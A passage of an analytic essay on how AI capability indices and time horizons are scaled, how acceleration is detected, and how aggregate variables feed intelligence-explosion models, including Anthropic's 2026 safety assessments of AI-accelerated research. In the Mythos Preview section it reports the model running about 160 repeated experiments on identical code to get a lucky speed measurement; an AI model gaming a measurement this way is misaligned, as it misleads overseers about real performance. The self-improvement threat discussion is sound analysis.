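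In 2024 the computer scientists Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied how serious such problems are in real multi-task benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each benchmark they measured diversity (how much the ranking of models differs from task to task) and sensitivity (how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that should be irrelevant). More diverse benchmarks were consistently more sensitive, and many existing rankings were highly unstable.

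Dominance helps to explain the trade-off. If the models come in the same order on every task, no choice of weights can change the ranking, but any single task would have given the same ranking. The more the tasks disagree, the more information each one adds, and the more pairs of models have an order that depends on how the results are combined.

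## Whether growth rates and accelerations of an index mean anything

People who agree on how to rank AI models can still disagree about how fast the models are improving. The capability scores that Ho and colleagues estimated climb steadily, with at most a gentle bend. METR's time horizons, plotted in minutes, stay near the bottom of the chart for years and then rise steeply, even though they cover many of the same models over the same years.

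### One history on two scales

Ho and colleagues' fitted line between the two measures shows how this can happen. If C is capability in their original units and H is the time horizon in minutes, then

H = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Suppose the best model's capability rises by exactly 0.5 a year.

| Year | Capability | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | | 2.6 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
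| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 104 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 659 minutes | 554 minutes |

Each 0.5 increase in capability multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.5), or about 6.3. Capability rises linearly while the horizon grows exponentially, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate either column from the other.

The same progress can seem to slow on one scale and accelerate on the other. If capability rises from 1.5 to 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5 in successive years, the yearly gains shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2. The corresponding horizons are 2.6, 16, 50 and 104 minutes, and their yearly gains grow from 14 to 33 to 54 minutes.

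Calculus shows where the disagreement comes from. Let H = f(C), where f is any smooth function that always rises, and let a dash after C or H stand for its rate of change over time:

H′ = f′(C) × C′

H″ = f″(C) × C′² + f′(C) × C″

Since f′(C) is positive, H rises whenever C does. The acceleration H″ has an additional term, f″(C) × C′², which depends on how the scale curves. For the exponential link, H accelerates whenever C″ is greater than −3.69 × C′². At the best models' usual pace of 0.55 units a year, that threshold is about −1.1. Capability growth could be slowing fast enough to stop within six months while the horizon is, for the moment, still accelerating. H and C are guaranteed to have accelerations of the same sign only if f is a straight line, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

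Percentage growth is meaningful for the horizon, which measures an amount of human working time and so has a true zero. When capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months, whether it is measured in minutes or weeks. Capability itself doubles at that rate only if it is proportional to the horizon.

### Claims about speed that hold on every scale

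Some statements about speed depend only on the order of the scores. If one developer reaches the level of GPT-4 a year after another, the lag is a year on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, because reaching the same level doesn't involve distances between scores. Gringras and Salahshoor find that the typical paper tests a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one. The size of that gap depends on the scale, but it wouldn't if the gap were measured in months.

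If one developer takes two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another takes one year, the second was faster over that stretch on every scale. A gap that contains another is also larger on every scale, so the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4o to o3, which lies within it.

Acceleration is harder to establish because this year's progress and last year's cover different stretches of the index, and the order of the scores does not determine which stretch is longer.

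A sudden change of pace is a partial exception. The best model is at a single level of capability at the moment of the change, so f′(C) is the same just before and just after, and it cancels when one speed is divided by the other. If capability growth doubled overnight, growth in minutes would double too. A change of scale could create or remove such a kink only if the new scale had a kink of its own at exactly that level.

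Nobody can observe the speed on a single day, because new models arrive only every few months. Analysts instead compare averages over long periods, and those averages do depend on the scale. Suppose capability rises by 0.352 in one year, reaching 1.7, and by 0.689 in the next. The second gain is about twice the first. Measured in minutes, the horizon goes from 1.5 to 5.4 and then to 69, so the second gain is 16 times the first.

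Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by predicting something observable. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a capability score of about 4.4. They describe this as three more jumps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or as a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Only the horizon can be checked against later tests. GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its release in August 2025, and the same trend gives 3.34 for November 2026, or a horizon of 38 hours. That is close to the working week that Faisal reports for models such as GPT-6 Astra, though the match is rough because METR has since changed its tasks. Such a forecast needs only a scale on which the past trend is straight and stays straight.

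### Whether the minutes measure capability

One way to choose between the charts is to assume that capability is proportional to the horizon in minutes. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. On that assumption, the 426 minutes gained in this one update would represent more added capability than all earlier work on AI combined.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at the low end of METR's range the jump nearly disappears. But the same oddity arises whenever a horizon more than doubles from one release to the next, because the latest step is then bigger than all the previous ones put together. On a logarithmic scale, which fits most people's impressions better, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings, while the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is more than six.

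Some critics of these charts attribute the explosion to how people's working times grow with difficulty. Studies of human response times often find that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and that a more able person is faster by a roughly constant factor. If each additional unit of difficulty doubles the time people need, a model that masters one more unit each year will have a horizon that doubles each year. The exponential curve would come from the relation between difficulty and human time, and the model's own progress could be steady.

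This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the logarithm is the right scale. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a firm might reasonably consider a model twice as useful if it can take on tasks twice as long. Someone who wants to know how clever the model is might prefer the logarithm. The choice of scale depends on the question, and the horizons fit both equally well.

### The curve that sets the intervals

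Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's trend as a real change in the pace of progress, which requires equal differences on the index to mean the same thing at every point on the scale. It grants that other things people care about may not move in proportion to the index. The critics reply that the differences are equal only because the index's equation assumes an S-shaped curve.

If scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, a model whose capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units should score 50%, 73%, 88% or 95%. Going from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same amount of progress as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first of those gains is about three times as large as the second. They repeatedly fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the scores and predicted the rest.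 The two did about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the S-shaped curve, so the scores give almost no reason to prefer one. The choice of curve probably affects the whole index much less than it affects a single benchmark, because a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another.

Even a perfect fit with the S-shaped curve would leave the scale open. Let θ = eᶜ and K = eᴰ, where D is a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The predicted score is then

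σ(α(C − D)) = θ^α / (θ^α + K^α)

This is the same equation in different symbols, and it predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. Where C rises by 0.55 a year, θ rises by 73% a year. If Epoch AI published θ instead of C, its chart would curve upwards exponentially, but the equation would fit the data equally well.

Chess ratings involve a similar choice, but their units have a clear meaning. The usual Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, and doubling that strength doubles the player's odds of winning against any opponent. C would have a similar meaning if all benchmarks had the same slope, because one more unit would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. In the earlier example with slopes of 2 and 4, however, one unit multiplies the odds by about 7 on the easier benchmark and about 55 on the harder one.

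A test designer could in principle collect only benchmarks with equal slopes. The critics answer that the resulting scale would measure the wrong thing accurately. The odds of winning a game are close to what people mean by skill, but the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly are only loosely related to how much mathematics someone can do. At the other extreme, one could let every benchmark have a rising curve of any shape. That would fit the data more closely, but any stretching of C could then be offset by redrawing the curves, so the data would determine only the order of the models.

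The smoothness of the published trend is only weak evidence that the index's growth rate means anything. For 17 well-known models whose scores Ho and colleagues list, the scores correlate at 0.99 with the models' ranks. A chart of ranks would therefore look much like a chart of scores, even though ranks contain no information about the distances between models. A developer could also make progress on the rank chart appear ten times as fast by splitting one large upgrade into ten small releases.

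### The bend of 2024

Ho and colleagues designed a test for acceleration. They take the models that were the best when released and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the program chooses. If the later slope is at least twice the earlier one, they count this as detecting an acceleration.

To check how well the test works, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which they knew whether progress had accelerated. When every model's progress doubled in speed and the scores were moderately noisy, the test detected the change within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the test never misses a real doubling, a positive result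 should raise that chance only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

On the real data, the program put the breakpoint in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which is just under the threshold. METR's data show a similar change at about the same time. The doubling time of the horizon fell from about seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

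These may not be two independent observations of one event. The obvious candidate for that event is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, although the fitted breakpoint comes several months before the first of them. The critics suggest that the tests may have changed along with the models, since people write benchmarks to separate the models they have or soon expect. Ho and colleagues' list gives this some support. Of the 39 benchmarks whose release dates they give, 22 date from April 2024 or later, and none from the four months before that.

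New benchmarks could distort the trend if they separate models more sharply than old ones. Suppose models improve by a steady 0.3 units a year, and old benchmarks have a slope of 2 and new ones a slope of 4. A year's progress then multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.8 on an old benchmark and by 3.3 on a new one. An estimate that uses the correct slopes gives 0.3 in both cases. An estimate that assumes a slope of 2 for the new benchmarks gives 0.6, so progress appears to double when they replace the old ones.

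The program estimates each slope separately, so it may avoid this error. But it can compare old and new benchmarks only through models tested on both, and the old tests are too easy for recent models while the new ones are too hard for early models. The comparison also relies on every benchmark having the same kind of S-shaped curve. The critics report that estimated slopes are on average about one and a half times as steep for benchmarks from 2024 onwards as for earlier ones. That could be because newer tests separate models more sharply, so it does not show that the program gets the slopes wrong.

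The subject matter of the tests may have shifted too, since many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding or work in several steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose that all abilities improve by 0.3 units a year until 2024, and that afterwards reasoning improves by 0.9 a year while everything else stays at 0.3. If reasoning has a fifth of the weight, the index's growth rises from 0.3 to 0.42 units a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. If it has four-fifths, growth rises to 0.78, which is 2.6 times as fast. Reasoning really does accelerate, and by the same amount in both cases, but the size of the acceleration in "capability" depends on the weights, as growth in the bread-and-lamp economy did.

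METR's measure could have a bend for the same reason. Its original tasks included both single actions that take people a few seconds and projects that take minutes or hours. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Long tasks therefore separate models more sharply, and the trend could steepen when models have mastered the short tasks and start to succeed at the long ones. In that case, the two measures agree partly because both shifted to many-step tasks at about the same time.

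Epoch AI looked for the bend in narrower data and found one in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The critics answer that most of the mathematics benchmarks are recent, and that WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope and so would not show the effect of a change in benchmarks. The results are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a real acceleration in mathematics and coding that did little to improve performance on WeirdML.

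Other readers of the critique doubted that the shape of the curve matters much. They argued that scores on different tests of AI models mostly rise together, so something general is improving, and that most decisions depend on whether that will continue. Another reader objected that grammar and vocabulary have improved while AI-written prose has not become noticeably better, so progress on the measures can mislead. The first argument is right about decisions that depend on when AI will be able to do a particular job, but it doesn't help someone whose decision depends on whether the pace has doubled.

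### A slope ratio in a safety assessment

Anthropic faced such a decision in 2026. Its voluntary safety policy requires it to judge whether a model can speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a version of the ECI as part of the evidence. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

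The method is close to Ho and colleagues' test. Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its own best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is so wide because the later line rests on very few models. Suppose a new model comes out every three months and the index has been rising by 10 points a year, but the latest model scores 6 points above the one before it. The new rate is 24 points a year if measured from the previous model, which is 2.4 times the old rate. It is 1.7 times the old rate if measured from two models back, and about 1.5 times if measured from three. All three figures use the same scores, and the acceleration is entirely due to the latest model.

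Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which left its score imprecise. Anthropic tried removing groups of benchmarks and models, and recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, by an amount that varied considerably with the data and the method.

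The policy's threshold also depends on scale, because "two years of progress" means the level that the old trend would have reached in two years, and that level depends on the scale on which one extends the trend. In the earlier example, capability is 1.7, grew by 0.352 in the past year and now grows by 0.689 a year. If the old trend is a straight line in C, two years of progress would bring capability to 2.40, which the faster pace reaches in about a year, a ratio of about two. If the old trend is a straight line in eᶜ, two years of progress would bring capability only to 2.17, which the faster pace reaches in eight months, a ratio of about three.

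Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, rather than relying on the slope ratio alone. They said that AI models had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It also points out that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any acceleration caused by AI would have come from earlier models. Several early reports credited Mythos Preview with a major research contribution, but the contributions turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or the model had carried out a human's idea.

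Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power for experiments. That calculation depends on assumptions about how research effort turns into progress.

The most important factor was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model was supposed to make a program faster and ran about 160 further experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance of this after three months of work on the software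 around it. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It restricted access to the model largely for a separate reason, the model's hacking skills.

This seems a sensible use of the index. The bend gave Anthropic a reason to look for a cause, and rescaling the AECI would not change what Anthropic learned from the interviews. But the answers came from Anthropic's own staff, and outsiders can check few of them.

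Anthropic's next *System Card* (June 2026), for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), compared with 158.9 for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. Two models released in between, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored below Mythos Preview and so did not enter the calculation. Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic inferred that progress had jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate, whereas self-reinforcing gains would have put Mythos 5 further above the old trend.

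That inference is reasonable, but the numbers support it only weakly. The two cards came out two months apart. The top of the range that Bontadini and colleagues report for the public index is 15 points a year. If the AECI normally rises that fast, it would gain 2.5 points in two months, or 5 at double the rate. Starting from 158.9, either gain would give a score inside the interval for Mythos 5. Errors that affect both models equally would partly cancel, so the comparison may be better than the separate intervals suggest, but two months is a short time to detect a change of slope. Anthropic also used internal measures of how much AI was helping its research, which showed a meaningful gain, mostly in engineering, but one well short of a lasting doubling of the overall pace.

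Anthropic kept the AECI in its July card for Claude Opus 5. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the AECI alongside other measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The September card says that the new model's effect on the pace of that research is in line with current trends, and that METR's outside tests were consistent with this.

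## Whether an aggregate can serve as a variable in a causal equation

Anthropic treated its index as a warning sign and looked elsewhere for the cause of the bend. Using an aggregate as a cause in an equation is harder to justify. Economists have examined this use most closely in the case of capital.

### The unit of capital

A standard equation for a whole economy is

Y = F(K, L)

Y is output, L is hours of labour and K is the quantity of capital, meaning all the ovens, lorries and buildings together. In the textbook theory, the interest rate equals the extra output that one more unit of capital adds, so it falls as capital accumulates. Keynes doubted that K was a definite amount, and Joan Robinson made the complaint famous in *The Production Function and the Theory of Capital* (1953). She wrote that students learn to measure labour in hours, and that their teacher then hurries on in the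 hope that they will forget to ask what unit capital is measured in.

Ovens and lorries have no common physical unit, so economists usually add up their money values to get total capital, K. But a machine is worth the present value of what it will earn, which depends on the interest rate. An oven that will earn £10 a year for ten years is worth £77 if the interest rate is 5% and £61 if it is 10%. At the higher rate, the oven counts as 20% less capital, although it bakes just as many loaves. An economist therefore has to know the interest rate to measure K, which makes it circular to use K to explain the interest rate.

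This circle is not fatal by itself, since a theorist can solve for K and the interest rate together, much as one solves for price and quantity in a market. But the textbook theory also requires firms to switch to methods with more capital per worker whenever interest falls. In *A Summing Up* (1966), Paul Samuelson gave a simple example in which no measure of capital makes this true. Firms can make a product in two ways. Method A takes 7 hours of labour two periods before the sale. Method B takes 2 hours three periods before and 6 hours one period before. Firms pay wages when the work is done and must cover interest on them until the sale. If *x* is 1 plus the interest rate per period, the costs in hourly wages are

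A = 7x² and B = 2x³ + 6x

| Interest per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

As interest falls from 150% to zero, firms move from A to B and then back to A, which economists call reswitching. The switches come at 100% and 50% per period, or about 7% and 4% a year if a period is ten years. No fixed figures for each method's capital per worker make the theory fit both switches. If A has the higher figure, the theory is right about the switch at 50% and wrong about the one at 100%. If B has the higher figure, the reverse is true. Output per hour also increases when interest rises from 75% to 150%, because firms switch from B, which needs 8 hours of labour, to A, which needs 7.

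Samuelson had earlier tried to defend the use of K. In *Parable and Realism in Capital Theory* (1962), he imagined an economy with many kinds of machine, none convertible into another. He showed that its wages and interest could behave as if there were a single substance called capital, described by a "surrogate production function". But he had assumed that, within each method, making the machines takes the same proportion of machines to labour as making the consumer good. The price of a machine in consumer goods then stays the same at every interest rate, which is Hicks's condition for a composite commodity, and two methods can switch rank in profitability only once as the interest rate changes. By 1966 Samuelson accepted that his result depended on this assumption. He conceded that the old account, in which lower interest always brings more mechanised and more productive methods, "cannot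 be universally valid".

Reswitching may still be rare. Han and Schefold (2006) looked for it in national tables of what each industry buys from the others and found one case in nearly 500 comparisons, with related anomalies in about 4%. A forecaster could accept that rate, but it is less reassuring for a theorist who thought K was a physical amount that could in principle be measured.

### When a total can replace its parts

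Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, spent much of the 1960s working out the exact conditions under which an aggregate capital stock, K, exists. In his basic case, each firm keeps its own equipment, while workers move to wherever they add most to output. Doubling both a firm's equipment and its hours of labor doubles its output. Fisher proved that such an economy has an aggregate production function only if all firms have the same production function apart from a multiplier on capital.

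Suppose a bakery with K old ovens and L hours of labour makes √(KL) loaves, and a new oven always does the work of two old ones. Four old ovens and three new ones are then equivalent to 10 old ones, and with 40 hours of labour they make √(10 × 40), or 20 loaves. Calculating the output of each type separately gives the same total if 16 hours go to the old ovens (8 loaves) and 24 to the new (12 loaves). But suppose a new oven is worth two old ones when labour is plentiful and five when it is scarce. The three new ovens then count as 6 old ones or as 15, depending on the amount of labour, so no single value of K can go into the equation beside L.

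Leontief had stated the general rule in 1947 that a total can replace its parts in an equation only if the rate at which the parts substitute for one another does not depend on anything outside the total. Fisher found that the conditions for aggregating different kinds of labour and output were just as strict. They rule out specialisation, so a bakery and a lamp works would have to hire the same mix of workers and make the same mix of goods. He concluded that, for practical purposes, aggregate production functions do not exist.

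Yet economists kept estimating aggregate production functions and getting excellent fits. To find out why, Fisher simulated economies of two, four or eight firms over twenty years in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Explanation of Wages* (1971). Each firm had a Cobb–Douglas function, so a 1% rise in its hours of labour raised its output by a fixed percentage. The firms differed in ways that ruled out a true aggregate, but a single Cobb–Douglas function still fitted their totals closely. It also predicted wages well as long as labour's share of total income stayed roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the steady share makes the function fit, whereas economists had often explained the steady share by the existence of an aggregate Cobb–Douglas function.

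### How bookkeeping can produce a good fit

Anwar Shaikh, in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (1974), and later Jesus Felipe and John McCombie in a long series of papers, traced the good fits to an accounting identity. All income goes to either labour or capital, so

Y = wL + rK

where *w* is the average wage and *r* is profit per pound of capital. This is true by definition, whatever the technology. Let *a* be labour's share, wL/Y, and write g for a growth rate. Then

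g(Y) = a[g(w) + g(L)] + (1 − a)[g(r) + g(K)]

If *a* is constant, adding up the growth over time gives, for some constant B,

Y = B × wᵃ × r¹⁻ᵃ × Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

If the part containing *w* and *r* follows a smooth trend, one can call that trend *A* and write Y = A × Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ, which is a Cobb–Douglas function with technical progress.

Suppose labour gets 75% of income. Hourly wages rise by 2% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, while the profit rate stays the same. Total pay and total profits then each grow by 3%, so income must also grow by 3%. An economist who fits the function will credit 0.75 points of this to labour, 0.75 to capital and 1.5 to technical progress. But the 1.5 points are just the rise in hourly wages multiplied by labour's share, and they would be there even if wages had nothing to do with what workers produce.

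Shaikh was criticizing Robert Solow, who in 1957 had attributed seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change. Shaikh invented data that spelled HUMBUG on a chart of output against capital per worker. He put them through Solow's procedure and got an almost perfect Cobb–Douglas function. Solow replied that his procedure assumed that wages reflect productivity and so could not test that assumption. He added that an ordinary regression with a steady time trend found no relationship in the HUMBUG data. Shaikh answered that a more flexible trend would restore the good fit.

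Felipe and McCombie's own simulations are harder to dismiss. They built artificial firms in which a 1% increase in machines raised physical output by 0.75%. When they valued everything in money and fitted the aggregate function, the estimate for capital was about 0.25, which matched profit's share of income instead of the effect of machines on physical output.

Solow never claimed that the aggregate function was rigorous. In a 1966 book review he called it "either an illuminating parable, or else a mere device for handling data", to be dropped once it stopped giving good results. That is a fair defence of using K to summarise the past, or to forecast while income shares hold steady, but a much weaker defence of using it to predict the effect of a government doubling investment. An identity holds whatever happens, so fitting it to past data gives no information about what would happen under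 a different policy.

### Capability as a cause of more capability

Some models of AI progress give capability the role that K has in growth theory. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI system gains by applying its own mental work to improving itself. He compares this process to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away.

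Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with computer chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. The claim is definite because anyone can count operations per second, though he doesn't offer it as a forecast, and physical limits would stop the speedup.

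The wider argument depends on quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the amount of knowledge and the difficulty of the next improvement. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who calls them "made-up quantities with no rigorous basis in reality". He answers with an extreme case. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe they would still need 18 months to design the next chip. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it does not establish the shape of the curve.

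The shape depends on the unit. One of the simplest equations for explosive growth is

dC/dt = C²

If dC/dt = C² and capability C starts at 1, the solution is C = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The same capability can also be measured by D = −1/C, which rises whenever C does and so ranks all AI systems in the same order. D's rate of change is (1/C²) × dC/dt, which is 1.

| Time | C | D |
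|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.01 |

Progress explodes on one scale and moves in a straight line towards zero on the other. Nothing in the second description suggests that D reaching zero is special, or that the line has to stop there.

A system's temperature can become infinite while its energy stays finite. Some systems of magnetic nuclei can hold only a limited amount of energy. As they absorb it, their temperature in kelvins rises to infinity and reappears at minus infinity, while −1/T rises smoothly through zero. In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound prepared a crystal of lithium fluoride whose nuclei had a negative temperature. A forecast that capability will become infinite therefore has no content until someone specifies what effect a unit of capability has.

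### Counting copies of a researcher

Two reports from the research organisation Forethought define an aggregate variable. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen after AI systems took over all AI research if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything besides hardware that improves AI, such as algorithms and training data. They count software as having doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher.

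In their toy model, one AI system writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so two systems fit on the same hardware. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. The total time approaches 8 months, at which point progress becomes infinite. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows.

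Outside the toy model, the balance depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but this threshold depends on the unit. If S is the number of copies and someone reported S² instead, every *r* would be twice as large and the threshold would be 2. When S counts workers, D = −1/S is no longer an equally good choice, because the equation uses the number of researchers at work.

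Counting copies is a real answer to the problem because the count has a true zero and an obvious unit. But most software improvements make AI better as well as cheaper, so Eth and Davidson also have to convert quality into copies. They count an improvement in quality as a doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. They admit that the unit is "murkier" before AI has taken over the research. The definition also resembles Robinson's circle, because it measures software by its effect on research and then uses software to explain how fast research goes.

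Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the exchange rate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Data on image recognition suggested that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. More efficient training also produces a better model from the same hardware. Small machine-learning experiments implied that each doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, while studies of human productivity implied 2.5. They chose 2 and, after several other adjustments, arrived at an *r* of 1.2. If the other adjustments stay the same, an exchange rate of 1.7 gives an *r* of about 1.0, and a rate of 2.5 gives about 1.5. The choice between two credible estimates therefore determines whether progress clearly accelerates or barely holds its pace.

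Davidson and Houlden recognize how uncertain these numbers are. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate a probability of about 60% that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

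The threshold also matters less in the short run than talk of infinity suggests. Eth and Davidson calculate that even if *r* is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Although this forecast doesn't involve infinite growth, it still requires a unit for measuring software improvement.

### Testing effective compute

Estimates of software progress usually start from effective compute, which counts better methods as extra training operations. The performance measure behind it only has to rank models correctly, because stretching the scale cannot change which models perform equally well. This is a large advantage over putting capability itself into the equation.

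The measurements are much less reassuring. Ho and colleagues use the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in training, k is the gain in capability from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The three Llama families give an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

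exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated annual gain ranges from 1-fold, meaning methods have not improved at all, to 50-fold. Much of this uncertainty comes from k, which is 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. These values imply annual gains of 4-fold and 20-fold respectively, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the families differ. Over three years, a 6-fold annual gain multiplies effective compute by about 200, while a 50-fold gain multiplies it by 125,000. A variable this uncertain can be used to argue that better methods probably matter a great deal, but not to determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

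Better data would narrow the range, but Ho and colleagues would still have to extrapolate, because nobody trains ten-year-old methods at today's scale. They assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Some other changes, such as a different procedure for adjusting the model's parameters, seemed to save the same proportion at every scale.

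This is Fisher's condition in a new setting, though none of these papers describes it that way. Effective compute is a single quantity if a better method always has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, as the new oven acted like two old ones. The different procedure seems to meet that condition. The transformer, probably the most important of these changes, does not, because the factor depends on how much compute the developer has.

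### Quality and quantity of researchers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to using a single software variable. If quality always converted into quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead uses two variables: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

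An explosion requires AI to quickly take on new tasks and to quickly need less computing power for each one. Without new tasks, the remaining human work limits overall progress, and without the efficiency gains, a fixed stock of hardware has to cover more and more tasks.

A general level of technology, A, underlies both variables, and in Tadepalli's words it "has no natural units". Replacing A with its square halves every elasticity with respect to A but leaves the ratios between them unchanged, and the condition for an explosion depends only on those ratios. The ratios come from growth rates that are observable in principle, so there is no need to measure the level of A.

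On Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency 1.07 times (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), just above the threshold of 1. Each doubling also doubles the range of tasks 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli declines to call this figure a probability because the inputs are so rough. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ tenfold.

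The split removes the worst of the problem, but it still treats quality as freely convertible into quantity within each task. The share of tasks automated also depends on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. If a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, this figure will be wrong too.

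### When greater intelligence hits a bottleneck

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the aggregate rate of research progress from the output on many tasks. The rate is a generalised mean of those outputs, of the kind that Fourati applied to test scores. The lower the exponent, here called θ, the more the weakest tasks hold back the whole project.

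Jones proves that if a research team spends its budget as well as it can, one number M summarises how good machines are at all the tasks they perform. M is also a generalised mean, and θ determines its exponent. For θ = −1,

M = (average of 1/√m)⁻²

where *m* is the machine's productivity on each task. Suppose one AI system has productivities of 1 and 100 on two equally important tasks, and another has 4 on both. The first has an arithmetic average of 50.5 but an M of only 3.3. The second has an M of 4 and is more useful for research.

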